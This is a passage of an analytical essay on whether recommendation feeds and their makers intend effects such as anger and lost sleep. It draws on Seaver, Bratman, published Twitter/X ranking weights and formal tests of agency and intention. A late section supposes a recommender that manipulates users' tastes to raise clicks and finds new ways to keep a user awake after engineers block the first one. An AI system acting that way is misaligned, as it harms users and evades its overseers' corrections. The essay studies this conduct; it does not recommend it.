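A programmer today would get the same number by the same multiplication. The mystics, however, believed that God had made the world out of letters, so they counted the arrangements of letters to understand creation. Toscano makes a similar point about machinery, using an example from the historian Lynn White. The technique that turned medieval European windmills to grind grain had earlier turned Buddhist prayer cylinders in Tibet and China. We can't tell from the arithmetic or the mechanism what people were using it for. Similarly, a company could use a ranking method to sell advertising, and a library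 could use the same method to help readers find books.

These examples make it plausible that a procedure's purpose depends on a practice, but they don't show that anyone in the community has that purpose in mind. In another of Toscano's examples, people join a public ritual to feel closer to one another, while the ritual as a whole assigns ranks. He calls this ranking a collective intentionality and allows that participants may be unaware of it. But an anthropologist could call the ranking a function of the ritual, as pumping blood is a function of the heart, without supposing that the community intends it.

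### Why the same algorithm keeps coming back

The anthropologist Nick Seaver had already described algorithms as culture in a 2017 article with that title. Toscano quotes his view that they are "unstable objects, culturally enacted by the practices people use to engage with them". Seaver illustrated this with a dating site in a Social Science Space interview, *Nick Seaver on Dissecting the Algorithmic Organism* (2018). A user who believes that the site rewards quick replies might answer every message at once. Even if he is wrong about the software, his behaviour changes the data and the engineers have to allow for it, so he has changed the algorithm by acting on a false belief. Engineers and other users have their own ideas of the algorithm and act on those, and Seaver thinks that none of them is dealing with "the real algorithm" behind these versions.

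The encyclopedia entry *Artificial intelligence* (Cearns, 2026) reports that anthropologists now commonly see algorithms as products of human decisions. Cearns illustrates the general approach to technology with an irrigation scheme in Sri Lanka. Farmers at the top of the system took too much water and left too little for those at the bottom. The slope of the channels made this possible, but the scheme also lacked the area's long-standing procedures for sharing water.

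Toscano agrees with most of this but complains that Seaver doesn't explain why algorithms often seem reliable and repeatable if they are so unstable. He answers that individuals can alter a script as long as its underlying intentionality stays recognisable. Khipu keepers, for example, could tie their knots differently from one another and still be counting households.

A simpler explanation for software is that computers execute stored instructions and companies pay people to keep the results steady. An organisation's structure can also produce a lasting pattern. Seaver's *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* describes a piece of programmers' lore known as Conway's Law, which holds that software takes on the structure of the organisation that makes it. For example, if four groups work on a compiler (a program that translates code for a machine), they will produce one that translates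 the code in four passes. This can happen even if nobody wants four passes and no wider culture favours them.

Toscano's explanation works better over longer periods. In ten years, engineers may replace every line of a feed's code and the company may reorganise its teams, yet people still open the app after dinner and expect something to watch. Stored instructions can't explain that continuity if none of the original ones remain.

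### Which practices a video feed enacts

Toscano's closest example to a feed is the dating app Tinder. He compares a match on Tinder to a jury's verdict. A match introduces a judgement that two people might suit each other. What people do because of that judgement, such as writing to a stranger or choosing photographs that will attract more matches, matters more than whether it is true. Toscano counts these habits and expectations, together with the code, as one "social algorithm".

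Putting a video at the top of a feed similarly amounts to a judgement that this viewer will like it now. When a woman opens her app in the evening and finds a video about sourdough, the practices of at least four groups have contributed to that recommendation. Viewers habitually watch something to unwind, and people learned crafts by watching others long before there were videos. Video makers follow conventions, such as cutting the loaf open at the end. Advertisers and media companies have bought and sold audiences' attention since the days of newspapers. Engineers customarily treat what people do as evidence of what they like.

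The feed joins these practices, so one ranking both entertains her and sells her attention. Toscano's definition fits this well and explains why the same code would make little sense in a society without leisure or advertising. But the definition doesn't identify a commitment to keeping this woman watching for two hours. Although watching for hours has become a recognised way to spend an evening, she did not choose it when she opened the app, and the practice alone does not show that anyone chose it for her.

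### Three objections

Readers who know the word "intentionality" from Brentano may suspect that Toscano has changed its meaning. For Brentano, it meant being about something. Toscano uses it for paths of action, and although he denies that an intentionality is a purpose, he names the groups of practices in his companion paper with verbs of purpose such as "to command" and "to calculate". His best reply is Brandom's, that social practices explain how anything comes to be about anything. A knot could be about forty households because the keepers treated it that way and could catch one another's mistakes. This explains the knot well, but it shows only that the knot is about the households, not that the practice of counting is, and the knot's aboutness is still derived. A feed would likewise get derived intentionality from a community, as a map does, but an intention requires more than that.

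It is also hard to see how such an interpretation could be wrong. One critic may say that the feed enacts a practice of relaxation, another that it enacts one of surveillance, and both will find examples. The companion paper concedes that its description is not "in itself" an analytical proof, because intentionalities are fluid. Toscano could answer that some readings do fail. If the numbers on the khipus had not fitted the census, researchers would have had to give up the idea that those cords recorded the same people. A reading of a feed could be checked in a similar way. If the feed mainly serves a habit of unwinding before bed, the company should be willing to add a button that ends the session at eleven. If it mainly serves the sale of attention, the company should resist the button when it reduces advertising income. Toscano proposes no such checks, and until someone carries them out,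 the evidence can't separate the two critics' interpretations.

The remaining objection is to the word "we", because a woman who wants to be asleep by eleven and a company that earns money from every extra minute she scrolls do not want the same thing from the feed. *Mindless Scrolls* (Kőszeghy, 2024), a doctoral dissertation in philosophy, draws on Åsa Burman's criticism that social theorists too often start from small groups of equals who cooperate, such as two people on a walk or the players in an orchestra. Toscano's account of protocols has the same bias. His example is a traffic light, which he says nobody would accuse of imposing its power. A traffic light helps all drivers get where they are going, so it is a poor match for a feed whose owner profits when users lose sleep.

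Toscano can reply that his theory allows for domination, since Hammurabi's laws served the king and made other people his subjects. That is true, but then anyone describing a feed has to say whose practice each part serves and who can change it. The viewer can scroll past a video, while the company can rewrite the formula for everyone. "We want through them" leaves out this difference in power, so it is a misleading summary of Toscano's own theory.

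### Groups that nobody recognises

According to Searle, money and marriage exist because people collectively recognise them. A piece of paper is a banknote only because we treat such paper as money. Kőszeghy's main argument is that algorithms now create social categories that don't need this recognition.

He found one when he checked how Google had classified him for advertising. Google listed him as "Married", although he was not, because his activity on its services resembled that of people who had told Google they were married. It also listed him as a "Bread maker", although he hardly baked. While he was writing the chapter, his label changed back and forth twice between "Married" and "In a Relationship". Nobody had to recognise him as married for the label to affect which advertisements he saw. Most people probably don't know that the category exists.

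Kőszeghy calls such categories "modulatory algorithmic kinds". In a traditional tax system, people write the rule for who counts as married, and only the membership changes. In a system that learns, incoming data can change the rule as well. Some systems don't need a label to start from. One study of millions of tweets by more than ten thousand authors sorted the authors into 20 clusters by the words they used, without first dividing them into men and women. Some clusters leaned strongly towards one gender, but the clusters showed many styles within each gender. A platform could treat the members of such a cluster differently even if the cluster had no name and its members had never heard of it.

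Kőszeghy infers that these learned categories depend on minds in a weaker way than marriage does. Marriage consists partly in people's recognition of it, which they have to maintain. A learned category exists because of engineers' decisions, but it may develop in ways that no engineer foresaw. He adds that a feed would go on sorting its users even if we all became "philosophical zombies", imaginary beings who behave exactly as we do but have no minds.

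This conflicts with Toscano's claim that we can design only what is "culturally available, collectively interpretable, socially desirable". Suppose a recommender groups the woman who likes bread videos with people who, after ten at night, watch slow films of hands at work. No culture has a word for this group, and perhaps nobody could interpret the numbers that define it. Toscano can answer that the feed still enacts a familiar practice, since advertisers sorted audiences long before feeds existed. This would explain why the company sorts its viewers, but not why its software arrived at this group.

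Kőszeghy's argument has limits too. He grants that Google's "Married" label could not have started without marriage, though he thinks the label might outlast the institution. The label also matters to Google because advertisers pay to reach married people, and the payments and the contracts behind them depend on collective recognition. His zombie example is less persuasive than the label example. In a world without minds, the numbers might still change the order of the videos, but whether they would represent anyone as married is part of the old dispute about original and derived intentionality.

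His argument is stronger when it concerns effects. A category can change what thousands of people see without any of them recognising it, even if the feed has no intention of its own. The more of its categories a feed learns from behaviour, the less we can use a community's practices to explain why it shows a particular video. To explain why this woman gets quiet films of hands at work at half past ten, we would also need to know what the engineers had trained the system to increase.

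## How a recommender system gets its objective

A system's objective function is the quantity that engineers train or set it to maximise. Nick Seaver, the anthropologist who described algorithms as culture, studied the people who choose and implement these objectives. He found that the process was slower than a manager picking an objective and a programmer typing it in, and that the aim itself changed along the way.

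Between 2011 and 2016, Seaver did fieldwork among developers of music recommenders in the United States. In an interview, Reimagining the Internet's *Slaps Roof of Algorithm You Can Fit so Much Taste*, he explains that company lawyers worried about what an observer might reveal. For a long time he could only interview people, some repeatedly over several years, and meet them at research conferences. Eventually a company he calls Whisper took him on as an intern for three months.

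In *Captivating algorithms*, Seaver (2018) describes a lunch with a man he calls Mike, chief scientist of a personalised radio service he calls Willow. Mike said his job was to make sure the music was "awesome". New listeners were a problem because Willow had no data about them, so it set its elaborate models aside and played them hits. "In the beginning, I'm just trying to get you hooked," he said.

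Seaver kept hearing developers talk about hooking and capturing users. Nir Eyal's 2014 handbook *Hooked* taught companies to build habits in their customers. Eyal had spent time at Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab, which BJ Fogg founded in 1998 to study how computers can change what people believe and do. This language was ordinary among developers by the time Mike used it, and he wasn't quoting Eyal or Fogg.

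At least one person at Willow, Mike, therefore had an intention in the full sense. He was committed to bringing new listeners back and planned what to play them with that goal in mind. But what he said at lunch is better evidence about him than about the company. In *Nick Seaver, Computing Taste*, a review of the book that came out of this research, Huang (2024) regrets that the book does not separate the views of chief executives from those of engineers and product managers, who may want different things from the same system.

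### From predicting ratings to keeping customers

The makers of the first recommenders had a different aim. Ringo, a system that came out of MIT around 1994, helped music enthusiasts decide which CD to buy. Users of such systems rated items, the software predicted their other ratings, and researchers judged it by how close the predictions came. Their standard measure was the root mean square error, or RMSE. Suppose a system predicts that a customer will give three films 4, 3 and 5 stars, and she gives them 5, 3 and 3. The errors are 1, 0 and 2 stars, and the RMSE is

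√((1² + 0² + 2²) ÷ 3) = √(5 ÷ 3) ≈ 1.29 stars.

In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could cut its system's RMSE by 10 per cent. A team won the prize in 2009, but Netflix never deployed the winning program. The program was unwieldy, and Netflix had moved from mailing DVDs to streaming, so it now wanted subscribers to keep watching and paying.

Researchers had also found problems with RMSE. People often gave the same item different ratings on different days, which limited how accurate any prediction could be. In surveys, users were no more satisfied when predictions improved beyond a certain point. At a conference in 2014, Seaver saw Netflix's head of algorithm engineering show a slide with "RMSE" in enormous letters, crossed out.

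Developers began to treat streaming logs as ratings that users gave unknowingly, and tended to trust them more than star ratings. They began to measure success with what Seaver calls "captivation metrics", such as the number of monthly users or the length of a session. A long documentary that a customer would give five stars but never gets round to watching is a bad recommendation by these metrics, although it counted as a good one when developers relied on star ratings.

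Developers often told Seaver that they wanted to help users, while the business side wanted to capture them. Both can work towards the same retention figure if they take continued use as evidence of satisfaction. That evidence is weak, because the figure also includes people who forgot to cancel a subscription or who keep scrolling because they are too tired to decide to stop.

Retention came to look like the sensible thing to measure because Netflix changed its business, researchers lost faith in an existing measure, and logs became plentiful. No single person decided that recommenders should keep users rather than inform them, but people then knowingly chose retention as the measure. Netflix engineers wrote in 2012 that they now focused on members' enjoyment, which they measured by viewing time and by how long people stayed subscribed.

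### Recommenders as traps

Seaver took the talk of capture more literally than the developers did and compared their systems to animal traps. He drew on a 1996 essay by the British anthropologist Alfred Gell, who held that a trap contains both the hunter's plan and a model of the prey. The trap carries out the plan while the hunter is away, and its design reflects what he knows about the animal. One of Gell's traps has a thread that releases a poisoned arrow when a chimpanzee stops to investigate it. Another drops a spear on a hippopotamus that walks underneath, too confident in its size to be careful. The thread trap depends on the animal's curiosity, so it would not work on the hippopotamus.

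Otis Mason, a curator at the Smithsonian, wrote in 1900 that a trap works as if the hunter's thought were "locked up in its parts". Gell later called the trap a "nexus of intentionalities", since it depends on the animal's purposes as much as the hunter's and does nothing until the animal acts.

Much of this fits Willow. The hits are bait, chosen using what Mike knows about newcomers, and they work only if the listener presses play. The service keeps playing them while Mike is at lunch. Gell's analysis explains how a device can be directed at an outcome it does not intend. If a hunter digs a pit and dies that winter, the pit may still catch a deer in spring. Nobody intends to catch anything by then, and the hunter never had that deer in mind, but his intention to catch deer explains the pit's shape. A feed could keep a woman watching for two hours in the same way while all its engineers are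 asleep.

Unlike a pit trap, a recommender builds its model from the behaviour of the people it serves. The model differs from one person to the next and changes with every retraining, whereas a pit reflects only what the hunter knew about deer when he dug it and does not change after a deer escapes. The recommender's model may include the fact that a certain listener stays for slow piano music after ten at night, even if nobody at the company knows this. In that case, nobody ever had that part of the plan in mind.

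A deer also gains nothing from the pit, whereas Willow's listeners get music they like and can switch it off. Seaver stresses that people enjoy being enchanted, and that Mike could sincerely claim to work in his listeners' interest while trying to get them addicted. Seaver therefore prefers to think in terms of traps rather than argue over whether users are free or coerced. He also describes infrastructure in general as "a trap in slow motion", which is too broad to help here. A public library is designed to attract people and keep them reading, and if that makes it a trap, the word no longer helps us find out who wants what from whom.

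A pit also usually has one digger, and Mike had once written Willow's algorithm by himself. By the time of the lunch, however, it was an ensemble of "dozens and dozens" of smaller algorithms, and he was running teams of teams, each with its own part of the system, as Conway's Law would lead one to expect. In another essay, Seaver reports that companies now use the law deliberately and rearrange their teams when they want different software. A manager can therefore change what a recommender does by reorganizing teams, without editing its code.

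### The ranking formula

The hunter's plan has a definite place in many feeds, which is the formula that combines the model's predictions into a score for ranking each item. It multiplies the predicted probability of each action, such as a like or a reply, by a number called a weight and adds up the results:

score = (probability of a like × weight of a like) + (probability of a reply × weight of a reply) + …

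TikTok's formula has the same form, according to a document that The New York Times described in 2021. In *Beyond Possessive Agency*, Mbioh lists its four terms, each with its own weight: the probability of a like, the probability of a comment, the probability that the user plays the video at all, and the expected playing time.

Suppose a user opens a feed of short written posts and the system has two of them to place. The model predicts that she will like post A with probability 0.10 and reply to it with probability 0.01. For post B the figures are 0.04 and 0.03. If a like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, the scores are

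A: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.050 + 0.135 = 0.185
B: 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 13.5 = 0.020 + 0.405 = 0.425

and B goes first. If an engineer lowers the weight of a reply to 1, they become

A: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.050 + 0.010 = 0.06
B: 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.020 + 0.030 = 0.05

and A goes first. The user, the posts and the predictions are the same as before. The order changes where the two scores are equal, at a reply weight of 1.5, and any higher weight favours B. Now imagine that A is a photograph of somebody's garden and B is an insult to the political party the user votes for. An engineer who raises the weight to get more conversation has moved the insult up, whether or not she thought about insults.

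### What Twitter and X have published

The weights of 0.5 and 13.5 are real ones from Twitter, which published much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan considered the formula the most important part of the release and the first of its kind that a major platform had made public. Twitter had to publish the weights in a separate file because its engineers adjust them so often that it stored them outside the code.

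That file soon changed. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, cites an early reading in which a reply was worth 27 retweets. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the revised values, in which a reply is worth 13.5 retweets. Post B would have ranked first under either version.

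These numbers are now history. Twitter became X, and in January 2026 it released the code of a new system built on the same kind of model as Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes Elon Musk's promise to repeat the exercise every four weeks. The early releases contained mainly a demonstration version of the model. The working weights came on 13 August 2026, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists them. Both the old and the new system use a weighted sum of predicted actions:

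| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Sharing by copying the link | none | 20 |
| Reporting the post | about −369 | −234 |
| Each second spent looking at it | none | 0.004 |

The older figure for reports comes from Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, and the figure for seconds comes from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a programmer's walkthrough of the new code. The last row reflects a change of policy, since X now counts how long people spend looking at a post. In 2023 Narayanan was glad that Twitter did not appear to count this, because people stare at trashy posts that they would never share. If the figure is taken at face value, a forecast of 30 seconds adds 0.12 to a post's score, as much as a 24 per cent chance of a like.

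With the weights of August 2026, post A scores 0.10 and post B 0.17, so B still goes first. But X also adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts when the author and the user follow each other. If that is true of A's author, A rises to

0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.25

and overtakes B. X's engineers apply further rules after adding up the terms. Posts by people the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score, for example, and an author's second post in the same feed loses three-eighths.

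Within a day of the August release, people were claiming that one report cancels 468 likes, because the weight for a report is 234 and the weight for a like is 0.5. X's developers added a note to the code to correct this. The formula multiplies the report weight by the probability that a particular user will report the post, not by the number of people who already have. Antipov adds that the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. A report therefore needs a large weight to have much effect, and even at 234 it changes the score, on average, less than half as much as a like does.

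The weights are therefore a poor guide to what a company values. A large weight can mean that managers care about an action or merely that the action is rare. Twitter's engineers explained in the 2023 file that they had originally set the weights so that each action contributed about equally to the average score, and had since adjusted them to improve the platform's overall metrics.

Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X's release leaves out the models that predict whether a post breaks the platform's rules, because spammers could use them. Published code also cannot prove that a company runs the same code on its servers.

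### Who contributes what

Managers, engineers and users all shape the objective of a feed like this. Managers choose the measure of success, such as how many people return each week. Engineers choose the actions to predict and the weights, and test their choices against that measure. Users supply the examples, and training turns these into predictions.

Engineers exercise more judgement in this than the word "algorithm" suggests. At Whisper, Seaver met a programmer he calls Brad, who built playlists that follow on from a song. Brad adjusted how much popularity or tempo counted, typed in songs and listened to the results. If they sounded good, he asked a colleague to listen, then the team and its product manager, then the whole company. The change was then tried on a small group of users who did not know they were testing anything. If those users listened less, the manager withdrew it.

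That last step can give the system features that nobody designed. Mike boasted that Willow measured the effect of every change on how much people listened and whether they came back. Suppose Brad's team tries a new setting and 61.3 per cent of listeners return the following week, compared with 61.0 per cent under the old one. The team may keep the setting without knowing why it works. Perhaps it plays better music, or puts a favourite song just late enough that people wait for it. Over hundreds of tests, this procedure resembles natural selection as Dennett describes it, which favours a design for a reason that nobody has represented. But Brad's team does represent the outcome it is selecting for, even when it doesn't know how a setting produces that outcome.

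Users shape a recommender system's behavior more than they know. Narayanan notes that two algorithms trained on the same data usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. If the users of one network like to argue and those of another like to share recipes, the same code with the same weights will produce two very different feeds.

Training can also settle choices that engineers used to write into the code. The makers of X's new system claim to have removed every feature they had designed by hand, along with most rules of thumb. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a commentary from a German media research institute, argues that political bias has therefore moved from the code, where outsiders could find it, into the trained model. The institute did not measure bias in the model, but it is right that when a model learns from users' behaviour that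 angry posts attract replies, that pattern does not appear in the code.

Seaver concludes that there is "no such thing as an algorithmic decision", because people chose a threshold or a source of data behind every one. This is a good reason not to blame software for a company's choices, but it does not follow that people made every decision. Someone at X set the weight of a reply to 5, but nobody chose to show this user post B before post A, and nobody could have predicted that order without running the model. The developers in his book seem to agree. Huang reports that they compare themselves to gardeners and park rangers, who look after something that grows without their full control.

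Mbioh goes further and places a kind of agency between the user and the platform. He argues that predictions have become so accurate that we can no longer tell what the system predicts from what the user does. This exaggerates how specific the predictions are. A model that gives each user a 4 per cent chance of liking a post is accurate if four in a hundred like it, whether or not it can identify those four. Even a perfect forecast would not merge the user with the platform, just as a customer still chooses a loaf when the baker knows exactly which one they will ask for.

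### Effects that nobody chose

Twitter's managers wanted people to use the service, and its engineers gave weight to replies. An audit of the feed found an effect that neither group was aiming for. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023, a few weeks before the company published its code. They collected about ten posts from the top of each participant's feed, and about ten that the participant would have seen if Twitter had shown the latest posts from accounts they followed. The participants then answered questions about each post.

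Of the political posts that the feed selected, 62 per cent expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of the latest political posts. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46 per cent, compared with 38 per cent. The political posts that the feed selected left readers with a worse opinion of the other side. Readers did not prefer them to the latest political posts, although they slightly preferred the feed's choices overall. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by whether participants said they wanted to see them. That reduced the anger but had another effect that nobody had asked for, which was that it tended to favour posts that people already agreed with.

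The audit shows what the feed selected but doesn't establish why. One possible explanation is that the formula gave replies a large weight, and an insult is more likely to get a reply than a post about a garden. But the researchers could not change the weights to test whether the anger would fall. Measuring how months of such a feed affect people's opinions also requires an experiment, rather than an audit of posts.

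Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) ran a very large experiment during the 2020 American election, with help from Facebook's parent company, Meta. For three months, they replaced the ranked feeds of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in how polarised they were.

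A newer experiment on X suggests why. In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks (*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, 2026). People moved from the chronological to the ranked feed used X more, and their opinions became more conservative on some questions, including the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect. Users of the ranked feed had started to follow conservative activists and kept following them after it was switched off. Guess and colleagues had only tested switching ranking off, so their result does not show that switching it on had been harmless.

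Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered X feeds without the company's help by giving 1,256 volunteers a browser extension during the 2024 US presidential campaign. For ten days, a language model scored the posts in each volunteer's feed for hostility towards the other party and for antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved such posts up or down. Volunteers who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The effect was small, but it appeared within ten days. The experiment is also the best evidence that the order of posts itself matters, because the researchers varied nothing else.

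Establishing that nobody chose these effects is harder. The formula can explain the anger on Twitter in early 2023 without anyone having intended it. It may also explain the move to the right on X, if conservative posts drew more replies, but X's owner has strong political views and could have ordered the change. An experiment would give the same results whether the ranking favoured conservative posts by accident or on instructions. To tell which happened, we would need records of what people at X knew and decided.

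### Whether a foreseen effect is intended

After someone has published an effect, a company can no longer claim that it didn't know about it. If it then leaves the weights alone, has it come to intend the anger? Two cases that Bratman discussed help answer this. In each, a wartime pilot drops a bomb knowing that it will kill children. One pilot bombs a school to terrify the population. The other bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the school next door will also be destroyed.

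Bratman thinks only the pilot who targets the school intends the deaths, and he bases the distinction on what each pilot does with his plan. The first has to work out how to make sure the children are there. He will reject any other operation that might lead to an evacuation, and if the children are moved, he has to find them or give up. The other pilot does none of this. If the school is evacuated the night before, he still bombs the factory and may well be relieved.

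We can ask the same questions about a company. Suppose users of a feed become less angry but send as many replies as before. The managers intended the anger if they ask the engineers to bring it back, but not if they are content with the change.

Something close to this happened at Facebook. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in The Washington Post in 2021 that from 2017 the company's formula counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Facebook's own data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts which drew angry faces were especially likely to contain misinformation and abuse. The company reduced the weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and violence and were as active as before. Facebook left the weight at zero, so it evidently did not want anger for its own sake, but it had known about the effect and tolerated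 it for about a year.

The conclusion would be different if activity had collapsed and Facebook had restored the weight for that reason. Its managers would then have been relying on anger to keep people active, and anyone who adopts a means to an end intends the means too. A company can also come to intend an effect without changing its formula, because its reason for keeping the formula can change. An engineer may raise the weight of replies hoping to encourage conversation, learn from a test that most of the new replies are quarrels, and keep the new weight because the quarrels bring people back.

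In a large company, the person who foresees an effect may also not be the one who sets the weights. If the data scientists know about the anger but the managers never read their report, no individual both knows and decides. On List's account, the company may still count as knowing if the finding is part of the information it acts on. If the report goes unread, that is doubtful, and it would be more natural to accuse the company of carelessness than of intending or even accepting the result.

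We can hold the second pilot responsible for the children's deaths without saying that he intended them. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick proposed instead that, in morals and law, we should count all the foreseen consequences of an act as intended. He wanted to stop people escaping blame by saying that they had not desired what they knew would happen. Defendants in lawsuits over the design of feeds now deny blame in much the same way. But Sidgwick's rule would also imply that the company intends to run up an electricity bill for its servers, since it foresees that too.

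Bratman's questions also apply to the woman who watched bread videos for two hours. A company that sets out to raise average viewing time intends some people to watch for longer, because the average cannot rise otherwise. It need not intend this of her in particular. Her lost sleep is a side effect, because watching the same videos over a long lunch would have served the company's goal just as well, and nobody there would have tried to move her viewing to midnight.

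Unlike the managers, the running software doesn't read reports or have reasons it could revise. In the simplest design, training only makes its predictions more accurate, and the ranking step only sorts the scores. Neither step accounts for how the user might change by next month. Some companies instead train their systems on rewards that arrive over many sessions, which could give a system an incentive to change what users like. If such a system kept a user up late, and then found another way to do so after engineers had blocked the first, neither the weights nor the managers' reasons would fully explain its behavior.

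## How to test whether a system pursues a goal

A feed that found new ways to hold people's attention whenever engineers blocked the old ones would seem to be pursuing a goal. The intentional stance lets us say so, but critics complain that it fits far too many things. It also lets us treat a thermostat as wanting the room to be at 20 degrees and believing that it is at 18. In his 1981 essay *True Believers*, Dennett imagined a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that the lectern will not move.

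Dennett replied that the story about the lectern predicts nothing we couldn't have predicted without it. He was willing to say that a thermostat has a few beliefs. But his reply leaves open how much an intentional description has to improve our predictions, and what we should compare it with. AI researchers have since tried to replace this judgement with exact tests.

### Whether behaviour depends on its effects

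In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects and it had a chance to learn this. A firm that has set its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would change the price if it learned that customers had become more careful with money. A rock that blocks a pipe as well as a valve does is not an agent in this sense, since it would lie there just the same if the pipe were wider.

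In symbols, let R be the system's rule, and let M be the mechanism that fixes how some outcome depends on its causes. Write do(M = m) for an experiment that sets this mechanism to m. The rule responds to the mechanism if, for some m and m′,

P(R | do(M = m)) ≠ P(R | do(M = m′))

while every other mechanism stays the same. Kenton and colleagues add two conditions to find out what the system is after. The rule must still respond when the outcome has no further effects, because otherwise the system may value it only as a means. The rule must also stop responding when the system's actions have no effects, because a response that continued would have some other cause.

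Their example is a mouse on ice with one square to its left and one to its right. It ends up on the side it chose three times out of four and slips to the other side once. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse sets off to the right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

The mouse sets off to the left if it has learned that the experimenter now usually puts the cheese there. It also sets off to the left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite the one it heads for. But it stops adjusting to the ice if its chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it ends up. The mouse therefore cares about its position only as a way to get cheese.

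A finished thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold. It has a goal in the thin sense, but it is not an agent on this definition. The thermostat together with its designers does count as an agent, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues treat trained software the same way. After training ends, a model generally can't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but the training process can. A feed-ranking model is therefore probably not an agent between retrainings, though the model and its retraining loop together may be.

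Suppose a recommender can show a user one of two videos. She clicks on A with probability 0.5, and A leaves her tastes as they were. She clicks on B with probability only 0.4, but seeing B changes her tastes and raises the probability that she clicks on the next video from 0.5 to 0.8. The expected number of clicks depends on how far ahead the system looks and on what a researcher changes:

| Case | Show A | Show B | Choice |
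|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.5 | 0.4 | A |
| Two steps | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 | B |
| Two steps, no change in tastes | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 | A |
| Two steps, tastes change either way | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 | A |

If B stops changing her tastes, the two-step system switches from B to A after retraining, so its choice depended on that effect. The one-step system shows A whether or not B changes her tastes. It would switch to B if B became more likely to get the first click, so it is also an agent, but it responds only to the first click.

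### Which effects a system intends

The last row of the table applies a different test, from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), which defines the intention with which an agent acts. Under this definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she wouldn't water them if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were certain to get the money anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

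To put this in symbols, let π be the policy that the agent follows, π′ an alternative, U what the agent gains, and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends Y if

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y as it would be under π]

and no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the inequality. For the two-step system, the left side is 1.2, the value of showing B. If the user's tastes change in the same way when the system shows A, the right side is 1.3. With nothing guaranteed, the right side is only 1.0. The system therefore showed B in order to change her tastes.

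Suppose B also keeps the user up twenty minutes longer, which has no effect on her clicks. If A kept her up just as late, it would still be worth only 1.0 and the system would still show B. Her lost sleep is therefore a side effect, by much the same reasoning Bratman applied to the pilot who bombs the factory.

The requirement about smaller sets covers actions done for several reasons. Ward and colleagues imagine that Alice gives to charity to help people, look good and pay less tax, and that none of these reasons would have been enough alone. Similarly, suppose that B also leads the recommender's user to turn on notifications, which bring another 0.3 clicks on average and raise B's total to 1.5. B still leads by 1.2 to 1.0 if either effect is removed, and by 1.5 to 1.3 if either is guaranteed under A. A overtakes B, by 1.6 to 1.5, only when both effects are guaranteed. The system therefore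 intends both, although testing them one at a time would suggest that it intends neither.

An agent's intentions also depend on its beliefs. In an example from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend this death. Ward and colleagues therefore apply their definition to the agent's own model of the world. This makes the definition hard to apply to a recommender that has learned by trial and error, which may store only the number 1.2 for B and nothing that represents anyone's tastes.

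They also give a version that needs only behaviour, in which a system intends an outcome if it acts differently once the outcome is fixed. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always makes the best choice, whatever the researcher changes, and departs from its alternative policy only for a strict gain. Few real systems are that reliable. If a real recommender passed the behavioural test, we could explain its choice by its effect on users' tastes, but we would not know whether anything in it represented those tastes.

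We also would not know that the system had made a commitment. Ward and colleagues argue that their definition of intention covers commitment because an agent chooses a whole policy, which settles its future actions too. But a policy can be just a table of responses. The two-step recommender does not plan anything else around its choice of B, whereas someone who intends to cook dinner plans her evening around it.

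### How strongly behaviour points to a goal

Both of these tests give a yes or a no, but people often pursue goals half-heartedly or badly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on Dennett's idea. It treats a system as goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it is trying to reach a given goal.

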